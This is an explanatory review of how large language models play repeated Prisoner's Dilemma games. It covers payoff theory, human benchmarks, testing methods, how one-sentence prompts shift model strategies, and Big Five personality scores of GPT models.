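# Cooperation and exploitation by language models in repeated Prisoner's Dilemma games: the effects of personality information and model generation

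## The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and how language models are made to play it

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a two-player game in which each player either cooperates or defects. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. Economists, psychologists and biologists use it as the simplest model of a conflict between private gain and the common good. Experiments with it go back to 1950, when Dresher and Flood tried it on two economists and found more cooperation than theory predicted (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, 2017).

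In the 2020s, researchers began having large language models play the game. A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces text in response to a prompt, or written instruction. The interest is partly practical, as Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) points to agents built on these models that already negotiate contracts, allocate computing resources and bid in markets. These agents meet the same counterparts repeatedly, so most of the experiments use the repeated game, in which the same two players make choices over multiple rounds.

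### One round, and why defection wins it

In each round, the players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets the temptation payoff, T. Two cooperators each get the reward, R, and two defectors each get the punishment, P. A player who cooperates against a defector gets the sucker's payoff, S. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when T > R > P > S. The usual values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in Large Language Model agents* (Sakai, Yokoyama and colleagues, 2026) uses these values in its study of models given their own personality scores.

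| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3 for you, 3 for the other | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| **You defect** | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 for you, 1 for the other |

Defecting earns a player 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is the better choice in either case. But if both players reason this way, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 each they would get by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing theirs alone. Researchers usually add the condition 2R > T + S (here 6 > 5), so that two players cannot beat steady cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other.

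### What repetition changes

A player who expects to face the same opponent again has something to lose by defecting now. How much depends on δ, the probability that each round is followed by another.

Suppose the opponent plays GRIM, a strategy that cooperates until somebody defects and then defects for ever. A player who always cooperates with GRIM collects R in every round, which is worth

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

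A player who defects at once collects T in the first round and P in every later one, worth

T + δP / (1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good when the upper sum is no smaller than the lower. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

With a three-in-four chance of another round, cooperating is worth 12 points and defecting 8. With a one-in-four chance, cooperating is worth 4 points and defecting about 5.3, so defecting is again the better choice.

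When the condition holds, two GRIM players have no reason to defect. Cooperation is still not guaranteed, because two players who always defect have no reason to change either. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016), a survey of the human experiments, therefore also uses a stricter test, in which a player thinks the other is equally likely to play GRIM or always defect. With these payoffs, such a player has a higher expected payoff from starting with cooperation only if δ is at least 0.6.

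### A known last round

All this assumes that the players never know which round is the last. If they know there will be exactly ten, defecting is the best choice in the tenth, as it is in a single-round game, because there is no later round to influence. Since both players will defect in the tenth round anyway, cooperating in the ninth brings no later benefit, so both defect there too. The same reasoning applies to the eighth round and every round before it. Game theorists call this backward induction, and always defecting is the only equilibrium of the ten-round game that survives it.

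Defecting in the tenth and last round is best whatever the other player does, as Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*. Backward induction also recommends defecting in the first nine rounds, but that is best only if the opponent will defect too. Against an opponent who answers cooperation with cooperation, defecting early loses points. So a model that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth may be playing very well, and it would be a mistake to call this a failure of backward induction when the opponent is a simple program.

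### The programmed opponents

Simple programs are the most common opponents in this research, and Sakai and colleagues use five. ALLC always cooperates and ALLD always defects. RANDOM cooperates or defects with equal probability each round. TFT (tit-for-tat) cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move, and GRIM is the strategy described above. Human play gives some support for using such programs, since Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) report in *Nicer Than Humans* that people tend to favour simple strategies such as ALLD, TFT and GRIM.

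All five programs are memory-one strategies, meaning they need to look back only one round. Such a strategy is completely described by five probabilities, one for cooperating in the opening round and one for cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Three other memory-one strategies are common in work on language models. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats a move that earned 5 or 3 and changes one that earned 1 or 0. Forgiver defects only when the other player has just exploited it. Generous tit-for-tat plays TFT, except that it cooperates after a defection with probability q.

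| Strategy | Opening round | Both cooperated | It cooperated, other defected | It defected, other cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ALLD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RANDOM | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| TFT | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| GRIM | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Forgiver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | q | 1 | q |

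Ten rounds are enough to show how these rules fare against one another:

| Match over ten rounds | First player's points | Second player's points |
|---|---|---|
| ALLC against ALLD | 0 | 50 |
| TFT against ALLD | 9 | 14 |
| TFT against TFT | 30 | 30 |
| TFT against a player who defects only in round ten | 27 | 32 |

ALLC gives ALLD 5 points in every round and scores 0 itself. TFT loses the opening round to ALLD 0 to 5, then both defect for nine rounds at 1 point each. Two TFT players always cooperate and score 3 points each per round. In the last row, a player who knows when the game ends defects in the final round, scoring 3 points in each of the first nine rounds and 5 in the last. TFT can never outscore its opponent in a match, but it won the tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod reported in 1980 because it scored so many points with players willing to cooperate.

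### Being exploited and exploiting

This literature conflates two meanings of "exploitation". A player is vulnerable to exploitation if it keeps cooperating with an opponent who defects, and it exploits if it defects against an opponent who cooperates. The natural test of vulnerability is play against ALLD, which always defects, and the natural test of exploiting is play against ALLC, which always cooperates.

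Against ALLD, each cooperative move earns 0 where defection would have earned 1, so the player gives up 1 point. Against RANDOM, cooperation earns 3 or 0 with equal chance, an average of 1.5, while defection earns 5 or 1, an average of 3, so the player gives up 1.5 points on average. More generally, against an opponent who cooperates with a fixed probability *a* regardless of what the other player does, each cooperative move gives up an average of 1 + *a* points. The loss is largest against ALLC, at 2 points a move, but it comes from declining to exploit the opponent, which few people would call vulnerability. A little cooperation with ALLD is not much of a weakness either, since a player has to try cooperating once to find out which kind of opponent it faces. TFT does this and scores 9 against ALLD, 1 point less than constant defection would have scored.

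The usual summary figure is the cooperation rate, the share of a player's moves that are cooperative. It means little without the list of opponents, because it depends on how they play. Over ten rounds, TFT cooperates 100% of the time with ALLC, GRIM or another TFT, about 55% of the time with RANDOM, and 10% of the time with ALLD. In an experiment with only ALLD and RANDOM as opponents, TFT would look rather hostile, with a cooperation rate of about 33%. An experiment with only friendly opponents could not distinguish it from ALLC.

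Only results broken down by opponent can show selective cooperation, which means cooperating with players who return it and defecting against those who do not. Overall cooperation rates and average points can't show it. Suppose one player cooperates with ALLC and defects against ALLD, and another does the reverse. Each has a cooperation rate of 50% over the two matches. The first player, who cooperates selectively, earns 30 + 10 = 40 points. The second earns 50 + 0 = 50, because it gains 20 more points than the first against ALLC and loses only 10 against ALLD.

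### How people play

Human results are a rough benchmark for language models. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* makes the cleanest comparison of known and unknown endings. In the study, 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles played for money. Some students played games of exactly four rounds. Others played games in which a die roll after each round gave a three-in-four chance of another, so the expected length was also four rounds. The study used two sets of payoffs, one with a slightly stronger temptation to defect than the 5/3/1/0 game and one with a slightly weaker temptation.

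Embrey and colleagues gathered older experiments with a known last round and ran new ones, in which each student played 20 or 30 games against changing partners. Their easier payoffs have the same relative gain from defecting as 5/3/1/0 but a heavier loss for the exploited cooperator, and their harder payoffs raise both.

| Human players | First round | Later round | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
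| Dal Bó: a single round | 9–10% | – | 9–10% |
| Dal Bó: four rounds, end known | 35% | 11% (fourth, last) | about 21% |
| Dal Bó: end unknown, ¾ chance of another round | 46% | 35% (fourth) | 38% |
| Embrey and colleagues: eight rounds, end known, easier payoffs, games 16–30 | 88% | 3% (last) | 55% |
| Embrey and colleagues: the same with harder payoffs | 57% | 4% (last) | 33% |
| Three older ten-round experiments, end known, final game played | 67–93% | 0–27% (last) | 47–66% |

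People do not reason all the way back from a known ending. They cooperate early and defect late, and in the eight-round games with easier payoffs, the breakdown of cooperation moved to earlier rounds so slowly that after thirty games it had not reached the first. When the end is unknown, cooperation depends heavily on the payoffs and the chance of continuing. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled 15 papers with 2,415 subjects and looked at the opening round of the seventh game each person played. Cooperation was 14% where the GRIM condition failed, 49% where it held, and only 56% where the stricter condition held as well.

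People cooperate at similar rates in longer games with one partner. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) takes its human data from a 100-round experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. Participants cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners kept changing.

These numbers are hard to compare with a model's for two reasons. First, the people had usually played several games before the ones that count, whereas a model typically starts each game with no memory of the last. People's first game may be the fairer comparison, and in the eight-round games with easier payoffs, cooperation over all rounds of that game was 48%. Second, the people played against other people, not ALLD or GRIM. Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2022), in *Facing the Grim Truth*, come closer to the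 set-up for models, because they told their subjects that the opponent was a robot playing GRIM. The payoffs put the threshold at exactly 0.5, so the best choice was always to cooperate when the chance of another round was above 0.5 and never to cooperate when it was below. With a 0.7 chance, 76% of students and 74% of online workers cooperated in the opening round. With a 0.1 chance, 10% and 26% did. Only 1–2% of subjects made the best choice throughout, so most humans did not play perfectly either.

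### Three ways of testing a model

The most common method is to ask the model for one move at a time, as in laboratory experiments with people. Researchers give the model a prompt containing the rules, the payoffs and a record of previous rounds, then add both players' moves to the record after each round. Because a model's answers vary by chance, they repeat the whole game many times. Fontana and colleagues ran 100 games of 100 rounds for each pairing of model and opponent, with opponents whose probability of cooperating ranged from 0 to 1. Sakai and colleagues adapted their prompt for 100 games of ten rounds. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues also used other models and people as opponents.

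No move in this game is wrong in itself, so a model that has misread the payoffs looks the same as one with unusual preferences. To check for misreading, Fontana and colleagues asked the models questions during play, such as what the lowest possible payoff was, which move a player made in round five, and what the current totals were. With the final prompt, the models answered most types of question correctly 80–100% of the time. An earlier prompt left out the running totals, and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, did markedly worse on questions about them because it had to add up the payoffs itself. Such errors may well explain some of the odd results in early studies. Models have also been trained on a great deal of text about the Prisoner's Dilemma, so familiar wording could affect how they play. Gao and Raffo therefore never name the game and call the two moves blue and yellow.

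Pal and colleagues ask models what they would do after each possible outcome of a round, instead of having them play a match. A match shows how a model behaves only in the situations that happen to arise. For example, a model that cooperates ten times with ALLC might be following ALLC, TFT, GRIM or Forgiver. The researchers describe the game with neutral labels, L and R, state what both players did in the previous round and what each earned, and ask for a one-letter answer. Each model answers 50 times for the opening round and 50 times for each of the four outcomes, which gives the five numbers of a memory-one strategy. The researchers can then use these numbers to calculate how the model would score against any opponent, including ones it never played.

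This method is somewhat artificial. The model has not actually played the round that the prompt describes, and it sees no earlier rounds, so the test would miss a gradual decline in cooperation with a partner who keeps defecting. Pal and colleagues partly address this with a version that covers the last two rounds, though this raises the number of situations from five to 21. With fifty answers, chance alone can also shift the measured cooperation rate by about 14 percentage points either way when a model cooperates about half the time.

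*Asking for a whole strategy.* Zúñiga Bolívar follows a procedure devised by Willis and colleagues, in which the model writes a complete plan for the repeated game in ordinary language and a model from the same company turns the plan into code. For each model and style of prompt, he collects 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and enters all 75 in a tournament with matches of 1,000 rounds. He asks for plans because earlier work found models unreliable when asked for moves one at a time. Code also takes little compute to run, so it is practical to simulate selection in whole populations of strategies (the Moran process). But the method measures how well a model can write an aggressive or cooperative plan on request, not whether it would act on such a plan in a live game. A cooperation rate from one of the three methods should not be compared directly with a rate from another.

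### Personas and the Big Five

Any of these tests can include a persona prompt, which gives the model a character, role or set of traits before play begins. In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) assigned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 one of five roles and checked whether it could turn ideas such as altruism and selfishness into moves.

A role like "selfish" comes close to dictating the move. Psychologists' trait scores are less direct, and they come with numbers. The standard scheme is the Big Five, which describes a personality by its scores on five dimensions:

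- openness: interest in new experiences and ideas, and creativity
- conscientiousness: responsibility, organisation and drive towards goals
- extraversion: sociability, activity and a taste for stimulation
- agreeableness: empathy, cooperativeness and tolerance of others
- neuroticism: emotional instability and sensitivity to stress

People taking the 44-item Big Five Inventory, a common questionnaire, rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and their score on each dimension is the average of eight to ten answers. Agreeableness is the dimension most obviously relevant to the Prisoner's Dilemma. Sakai and colleagues cite human studies in which agreeable people cooperate more, especially early in a repeated game, and are easier to exploit.

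Stating a personality trait in the prompt may shift a model's general disposition, or it may only hint at which move the researcher expects, since "agreeable" and "cooperate" are closely related in ordinary English. These two effects are hard to separate. Fontana and colleagues left personas out of their prompts for a related reason, because a model given a character tends to play it, and researchers then can't see how the model behaves without one.

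## How models play when told only the rules, and what one added sentence changes

The earliest experiments gave models little more than the payoffs and a record of past rounds. Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds against a program that defects in the first round and cooperates in every later one. After that one defection, GPT-4 never cooperated again. Relabelling the moves or changing points to dollars made no difference. But when the researchers added that the other player sometimes makes mistakes, GPT-4 went back to cooperating in round three. When they told GPT-4 exactly what the program would do, it defected in all ten rounds. Constant defection scores highest against an opponent that will cooperate regardless, so the experiment can't really separate punishment from exploitation.

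Fontana and colleagues used longer games and opponents that cooperate at random with a fixed probability. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds with every opponent that ever defected, and in nearly all rounds with the one that never did. GRIM would produce this pattern. If the opponent cooperates 90% of the time, its first defection comes after about ten rounds on average, and GRIM defects for the other ninety. Llama 2 hardly cooperated until the opponent cooperated more than 40% of the time, and most of its shift to cooperation came between 60% and 70%. GPT-3.5 discriminated least between opponents. It cooperated 20–40% of the time with those that mostly defected, and did not cooperate fully even with ALLC.

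Llama 3's caution was sound play, because these opponents don't react to the model's moves and every cooperative move therefore loses points. Fontana and colleagues nonetheless call Llama 3 exploitative, and the other two models more cooperative than people. Llama 2 also had trouble with long records. When the prompt included all past rounds, it stopped cooperating with ALLD within five to ten rounds, then gradually resumed, and cooperated fully after round 50. It kept defecting when the prompt included only the last ten rounds.

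### Five models, five strategies

Pal and colleagues asked five models the five questions that define a memory-one strategy. The models were Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic), Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), GPT-4o and GPT-5 (OpenAI), and Llama 3.3 (Meta). The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, and the prompt mentioned "several rounds" without giving a number. The table shows how many of 50 answers were cooperative.

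| Model | Opening round | Both cooperated | It cooperated, other defected | It defected, other cooperated | Both defected | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay, lose-shift (roughly) |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | GRIM |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift |
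| Llama 3.3 | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat (roughly) |

All five models keep cooperating after a round in which both players cooperated, and only Gemini ever defects in the first round. Only Llama ever cooperates right after the other player has exploited it. The models differ mainly in what they do after defecting themselves. Claude returns to cooperation whatever the other player did in that round, so it defects only when the other player has just exploited it. GPT-4o never returns to cooperation. GPT-5 always cooperates after a mutual defection, but does so about half the time after exploiting a cooperator.

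Gemini almost always defects again after successfully exploiting the other player. After mutual defection, it cooperates in 42% of its answers, slightly closer to GRIM's 0% than to the 100% of win-stay, lose-shift. Llama's label, generous tit-for-tat, is also only approximate. That strategy would forgive the other player's defection equally often whether it had itself cooperated or defected, but Llama forgives 26% of the time in one case and 56% in the other.

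Pal and colleagues set the models to give nearly repeatable answers, so fifty identical replies from a model are much weaker evidence than the same reply from fifty people. They show that the model's answer to this exact wording is stable, but later results show that a small change of wording can alter it greatly.

### Partners, rivals and a 1% chance of stopping

To judge these strategies, Pal and colleagues use three definitions from game theory:

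- A strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no opponent can earn more against it than it earns against a copy of itself.
- A partner is a Nash equilibrium strategy that also cooperates fully with its copy.
- A rival is a strategy that never earns less than its opponent, whoever the opponent is. ALLD is the plainest example.

In an endless game, where only the long-run average payoff counts, all five models' strategies are partners. GPT-4o's strategy, GRIM, is also a rival, because the one round it loses to a defector doesn't affect that average. If the game instead has a 1% chance of ending after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies are still equilibria.

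Forgiver shows why. Suppose a player always defects against it. Forgiver cooperates in the first round and defects in the second, then cooperates again because both players have just defected. The defector therefore earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on. That averages 3, exactly what steady cooperation pays, so in an endless game the defector gains nothing. In a game that may stop, early points count for more than later ones, and the 5 comes before the 1. If δ is the chance of another round, the defector's average is

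(5 + δ) / (1 + δ),

which is above 3 whenever δ is below 1. With a 1% stopping chance it is 3.01, so Claude's strategy fails the test by a hair. With a 50% stopping chance it is 3.67, which is a serious weakness.

GPT-5's strategy fails for the same reason, because it responds to constant defection in the same way. Gemini's fails because it sometimes opens with a defection, which disrupts cooperation between two copies of it. They average 2.96 points a round, less than the 2.98 that Claude's strategy averages against Gemini's. Llama's strategy survives because it cooperates with a constant defector in only about 43% of rounds, so the defector averages about 2.7 points a round.

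To measure how badly each strategy fails, Pal and colleagues also generated a million random memory-one opponents. At the 1% stopping chance, about 2% of these opponents earn more against Claude's strategy than that strategy earns against itself, compared with 0.8% for GPT-5 and below 0.01% for Gemini.

### When the game gets shorter or cooperation costs more

People cooperate less when a game is likely to end soon. Pal and colleagues tested whether the models do the same by adding a sentence that gave the chance of the game ending after each round as 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%.

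Claude's answers did not change. Llama's hardly varied between the four values either, and almost exactly matched GRIM. But Llama had been much more forgiving when the prompt mentioned only "several rounds". It had then cooperated after exploiting the other player in 49 answers out of 50, and it never did so once the prompt stated a 1% chance of stopping.

GPT-5 and Gemini cooperated less as the stopping chance rose, which is the right direction in theory. Between a 1% and a 50% stopping chance, GPT-5's cooperation rate fell from 86% to 18% after it had exploited the other player, and from 100% to 64% after mutual defection. Gemini's cooperation rate in the opening round fell from 98% to 46%, though a second table in the supplement gives 20% instead of 46%. GPT-4o always cooperated until either player defected, and how often it cooperated again after mutual defection rose and fell without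 any clear pattern. By contrast, in the earlier experiments by Akata and colleagues, GPT-4 defected in every round when any stopping chance was mentioned, however small.

Cooperation can be sustained at all four values, though 50% is exactly the limit for GRIM. A model that still opens with cooperation at 50% is therefore not making a mistake if it punishes defection hard enough, but Claude doesn't punish it that hard.

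A separate prompt described a single round and ruled out any further interaction. Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each defected in all 50 answers, while Gemini cooperated in 8 of 50 and Llama in all 50. So Claude plays differently when there is only one round, even though it plays the same whether the expected number of rounds is two or a hundred.

Pal and colleagues also varied how much a player gives up by cooperating. In these prompts, each player got 10 if both cooperated and x if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 10 + x and the cooperator got 0. Defecting therefore gains a player x in any single round, whatever the other player does. With these payoffs, GRIM can sustain cooperation only if δ ≥ x/10, so at x = 9 the chance of another round has to be at least 90%.

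Claude gave the same answers as Forgiver at every value of x from 0 to 9, where x is the number of points a player gives up in a round by cooperating. A player who always defects against Forgiver earns 10 + x and x points in alternate rounds, an average of 5 + x. This is more than the 10 points a round from mutual cooperation when x is above 5. At x = 9, the defector would average 14 points a round and Claude would average 4.5.

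The other models reacted in quite different ways:

- Gemini's cooperation in the opening round fell from 100% at no cost to 10% at x = 9.
- GPT-5 kept opening with cooperation, but its cooperation after mutual defection fell from 98% at x = 1 to 48% at x = 9.
- GPT-4o stayed close to GRIM from x = 2 upwards, which is a good choice at almost any cost if the game is long.
- Llama was erratic. Its cooperation after the other player had exploited it fell from 86% at x = 1 to 10% at x = 5, then climbed back to 44% at x = 8.

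At x = 10 there is no dilemma, because mutual defection earns as many points as mutual cooperation. GPT-5 came close to always defecting (ALLD), which is reasonable here. Llama cooperated in 94% of its answers even after the other player had exploited it. In a simulated match between these two strategies, GPT-5's strategy averages 18 points a round and Llama's averages 2.

### Ten rounds with a known end

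Pal and colleagues also had the models play real matches, one ten-round game for each of the 15 pairings, including each model with itself. When told the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated in every round. When told it would last exactly ten, four of the five still cooperated throughout, but GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth in all five of its games.

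The other four models each cooperated in the last round, giving up 2 points against a cooperator and 1 point against GPT-5. GPT-5 beat each of them 32 to 27.

GPT-5 took only the first step of backward induction, defecting in round ten but not in round nine. Judging by how the other models respond to a defection, this was the highest-scoring way to play against them. If GPT-5 had also defected in round nine, it would have scored 5 points in that round, but most of its opponents would then have defected in round ten, leaving it with about 6 or 7 points from the two rounds instead of 8.

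One game per pairing is weak evidence, although answers hardly vary at these settings. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports results from a much larger set of ten-round games with a known end. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in the last round 0% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 57% of the time.

### One added sentence

Pal and colleagues tested how easily a prompt can steer the models by adding one of nine sentences after the rules and asking the same five questions again. The table gives the closest named strategy for each model. The symbol ≈ marks an approximate match, and WSLS stands for win-stay, lose-shift.

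| Added sentence | Llama 3.3 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Exploit the other agent as much as possible." | ≈ ALLD | ≈ ALLD | ALLD | ALLD | ALLD |
| "Try to get more points than the other agent." | ≈ GRIM | ≈ ALLD | ALLD | ALLD | ALLD |
| "Maximize your own number of points." | GRIM | ≈ WSLS | ALLD | ≈ ALLD | ≈ ALLD |
| "Think about winning." | GRIM | ≈ GRIM | ALLD | ≈ ALLD | ALLD |
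| "Play like a pro." | GRIM | ≈ WSLS | ≈ WSLS | ≈ GRIM | ≈ GRIM |
| "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit." | ≈ Forgiver | ≈ Forgiver | ALLC | ≈ Forgiver | ALLC |
| "Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare." | ≈ Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver | ≈ ALLC | ≈ Forgiver |
| "Think about fair outcomes." | ≈ Forgiver | ≈ Forgiver | Forgiver | ≈ ALLC | ≈ Forgiver |
| "Be a saint." | ≈ Forgiver | ALLC | ALLC | ALLC | ALLC |

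When the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" was added to the prompt, Claude and GPT-4o went from cooperating in all 50 opening-round answers to cooperating in none, and Gemini went from 41 to none. The sentence adds almost nothing to the rules, which already state that the final reward is the total number of points. This makes the change more surprising than the defection that follows when a prompt orders models to exploit.

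The sentence also backfires when all five models receive it. Pal and colleagues ran simulated tournaments in which each strategy played all five, including a copy of itself. A strategy's total was the sum of its average points per round in the five matches. Claude's total was 14.98 when no model had the sentence and 6.78 when all five did. Llama, which had answered the sentence with GRIM, came first in the second case with 8.97, because it could still cooperate with GPT-5 and with its own copy.

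GPT-5 was harder to move away from cooperation than Claude, Gemini or GPT-4o. It still opened with cooperation in at least 49 of 50 answers after "Maximize your own number of points" and "Think about winning". It mostly opened with defection only when the sentence set it directly against the other player. It opened with cooperation in 1 of 50 answers after "Try to get more points than the other agent" and in 7 after "Exploit the other agent as much as possible". Llama switched to mostly defecting only after the instruction to exploit, and it still opened with cooperation in 11 answers.

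A friendly sentence meant to stop an agent from exploiting others may also produce an agent that anyone can exploit. "Accumulate many points, but do not exploit" leaves a player free to retaliate, but Claude and GPT-4o stopped retaliating. They cooperated in all 50 answers after the other player had exploited them, and GPT-5 did so in 30. "Be a saint" turned every model except Llama into ALLC, the strategy of always cooperating.

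The two sentences about welfare and fairness did less overall to stop models from punishing exploitation. Claude, GPT-5 and Llama still punished it almost every time. Gemini mostly stopped, giving 40 cooperative answers out of 50 after the welfare sentence and 48 after the fairness sentence. GPT-4o gave 26 after the welfare sentence but only 3 after the fairness sentence.

With "Play like a pro" added to the prompt, Claude cooperated after exploiting the other player in 5 answers, down from 50, and Llama in none, down from 49, although the added sentence doesn't indicate which move is wanted.

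Adding one sentence to the prompt can therefore switch Claude from ALLD to ALLC, a bigger difference than between any two of the models under the plain prompt. Describing one of these models as cooperative makes little sense without giving the prompt.

### Tournaments, and 240 classical programs

Pal and colleagues report that Claude's strategy won 12 of the 15 tournaments they ran without an added competitive or cooperative sentence, but the tables in their supplement show it first or tied for first in only seven, and last in two.

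The ranking hardly matters in most of these tournaments, because four of the five models almost never defect first and nearly every match settles at mutual cooperation. Forgiver does well among players who rarely take advantage of it. Under the plain prompt, GPT-5 beat Claude by 14.9793 points to 14.9792. The gaps are large only where defection is most tempting. At x = 9, Gemini won with 56.3 points and Claude came last with 44.8, and the order was the same at the 50% stopping chance.

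Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered models in a tournament with a much wider range of opponents, 240 programs made up of the entries to Axelrod's original tournament and strategies researchers have devised since. The model chose one move at a time and could see the full record of play. Matches lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of stopping after each round, and the researchers ran each pairing 20 times. They report that the models matched or beat the best programs. The models usually reached mutual cooperation with cooperative programs and shifted towards defection against hostile ones.

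Some of this evidence is a count of wins, a poor measure in this game, as TFT's tournament record shows. The prompt also named the game and called the moves "cooperate" and "defect", so the models may have drawn on training text about Axelrod's tournaments.

In a second experiment, the opponent changed strategy partway through the match. When it switched from cooperating to defecting, the models' cooperation rate immediately dropped by about 20%, then slowly recovered. The best model took an average of 3.7 rounds to adjust to a switch, compared with 5.4 for ten human volunteers.

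These figures are weak evidence. Singh and colleagues don't name the models, and their introduction contradicts their results by describing models as slower to adapt than people. Some of the numbers also look impossible. They report that, against opponents that never switched, the model cooperated in 81.4% of its moves and earned a payoff of 4.25. If that payoff is an average per round, it can't be right, because a player who cooperates that often can earn at most about 3.4 points a round, even if the opponent never defects.

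### Hypothetical answers and actual play

The ten-round games only weakly test whether models would act on their hypothetical answers. Hardly any players defected, so the situations that distinguish Forgiver from GRIM never came up.

The prompts that describe two past rounds give a better check because they give the same models more history. The answers are enough to calculate how often each model would cooperate with ALLD in a long match.

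| Model | Cooperation with ALLD, from one-round answers | From two-round answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 50% | 33% |
| Llama 3.3 | 43% | 67% |

Going by its answers, Claude with one round in the prompt would cooperate with a constant defector every second round. With two rounds in the prompt, it cooperates again only after two mutual defections, which means every third round. A defector then averages 2.3 points per round against it, and Claude's strategy is no longer easy to exploit.

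Llama does the opposite. It cooperates twice, defects once and starts over, which gives the defector about 3.7 points a round. Pal and colleagues therefore find that the two-round strategies of Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 are partners when the chance of stopping is close to zero, while those of Gemini and Llama are not even equilibria. Only GPT-4o gets the same result with both lengths of history. In a real match, a model usually sees the whole record, so its strategy could differ again.

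*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment with 234 participants, most of whom played against GPT-5.2 in games with an 80% chance of another round after each one. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round at least 90% of the time and was rarely the first to defect, which is roughly what GPT-5's hypothetical answers would suggest.

Hypothetical answers and actual play differ after cooperation breaks down. When asked, GPT-5 nearly always says it would cooperate again right after a mutual defection, even when told there is a 20% chance of the game ending. In actual play, GPT-5.2 kept punishing for longer than people do, and tit-for-tat (TFT) described its play best. The model versions and payoffs also differed, so this doesn't prove that hypothetical answers mislead, but it suggests they are more reliable about how a model starts a game than about how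 it returns to cooperation.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) used real matches from evolutionary tournaments to calculate how often older models cooperated after each outcome. In these matches, Claude was forgiving, while Gemini was quick to exploit cooperators and retaliate against defectors. These results fit the hypothetical answers fairly well.

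Huynh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained classifiers to recognise ALLC, ALLD, TFT and win-stay, lose-shift, then applied them to ten-round matches between models. The detected strategy depended heavily on whether the prompt was in English or Vietnamese. The classifiers can tell the three cooperative strategies apart only if a player defects, and they can't identify GRIM or Forgiver because neither is among their categories.

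The results for Llama seem to conflict most. Llama 3 played like GRIM in the matches run by Fontana and colleagues, while Llama 3.3 was the most forgiving of the five models under Pal and colleagues' plain prompt. But Fontana and colleagues had also told their models to get the highest possible number of points in the long run. When Pal and colleagues added "Maximize your own number of points" to their prompt, Llama 3.3 answered as GRIM would in all five situations. The instruction to maximize points may explain the conflict better than the change of model or the use of hypothetical questions.

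## Giving a model its own personality scores

Sakai and colleagues had three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5, fill in a personality questionnaire. They then put each model's own scores into its prompt and compared its play with and without them. This is less direct than an instruction such as "Be a saint", which comes close to telling a model which move to make. Earlier researchers had pushed models towards a trait, in one case by steering their internal activations, but often without first measuring how strongly the model already showed the trait or quantifying the push.

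If a personality questionnaire captures how a model behaves, adding the model's own scores to its prompt shouldn't change its behavior much.

### The questionnaire

The models answered the 44 items of the Big Five Inventory one at a time. The researchers repeated the questionnaire 20 times per model and averaged the scores. They compared the averages with norms from *Development of Personality in Early and Middle Adulthood* (Srivastava, John and colleagues, 2003), an internet study of 132,515 adults aged 21 to 60. The last row shows the standard deviation of the human scores.

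| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 4.58 | 4.06 | 3.78 | 4.24 | 1.96 |
| GPT-4o | 4.68 | 4.12 | 3.15 | 4.27 | 1.98 |
| GPT-5 | 4.69 | 4.69 | 3.10 | 4.27 | 2.11 |
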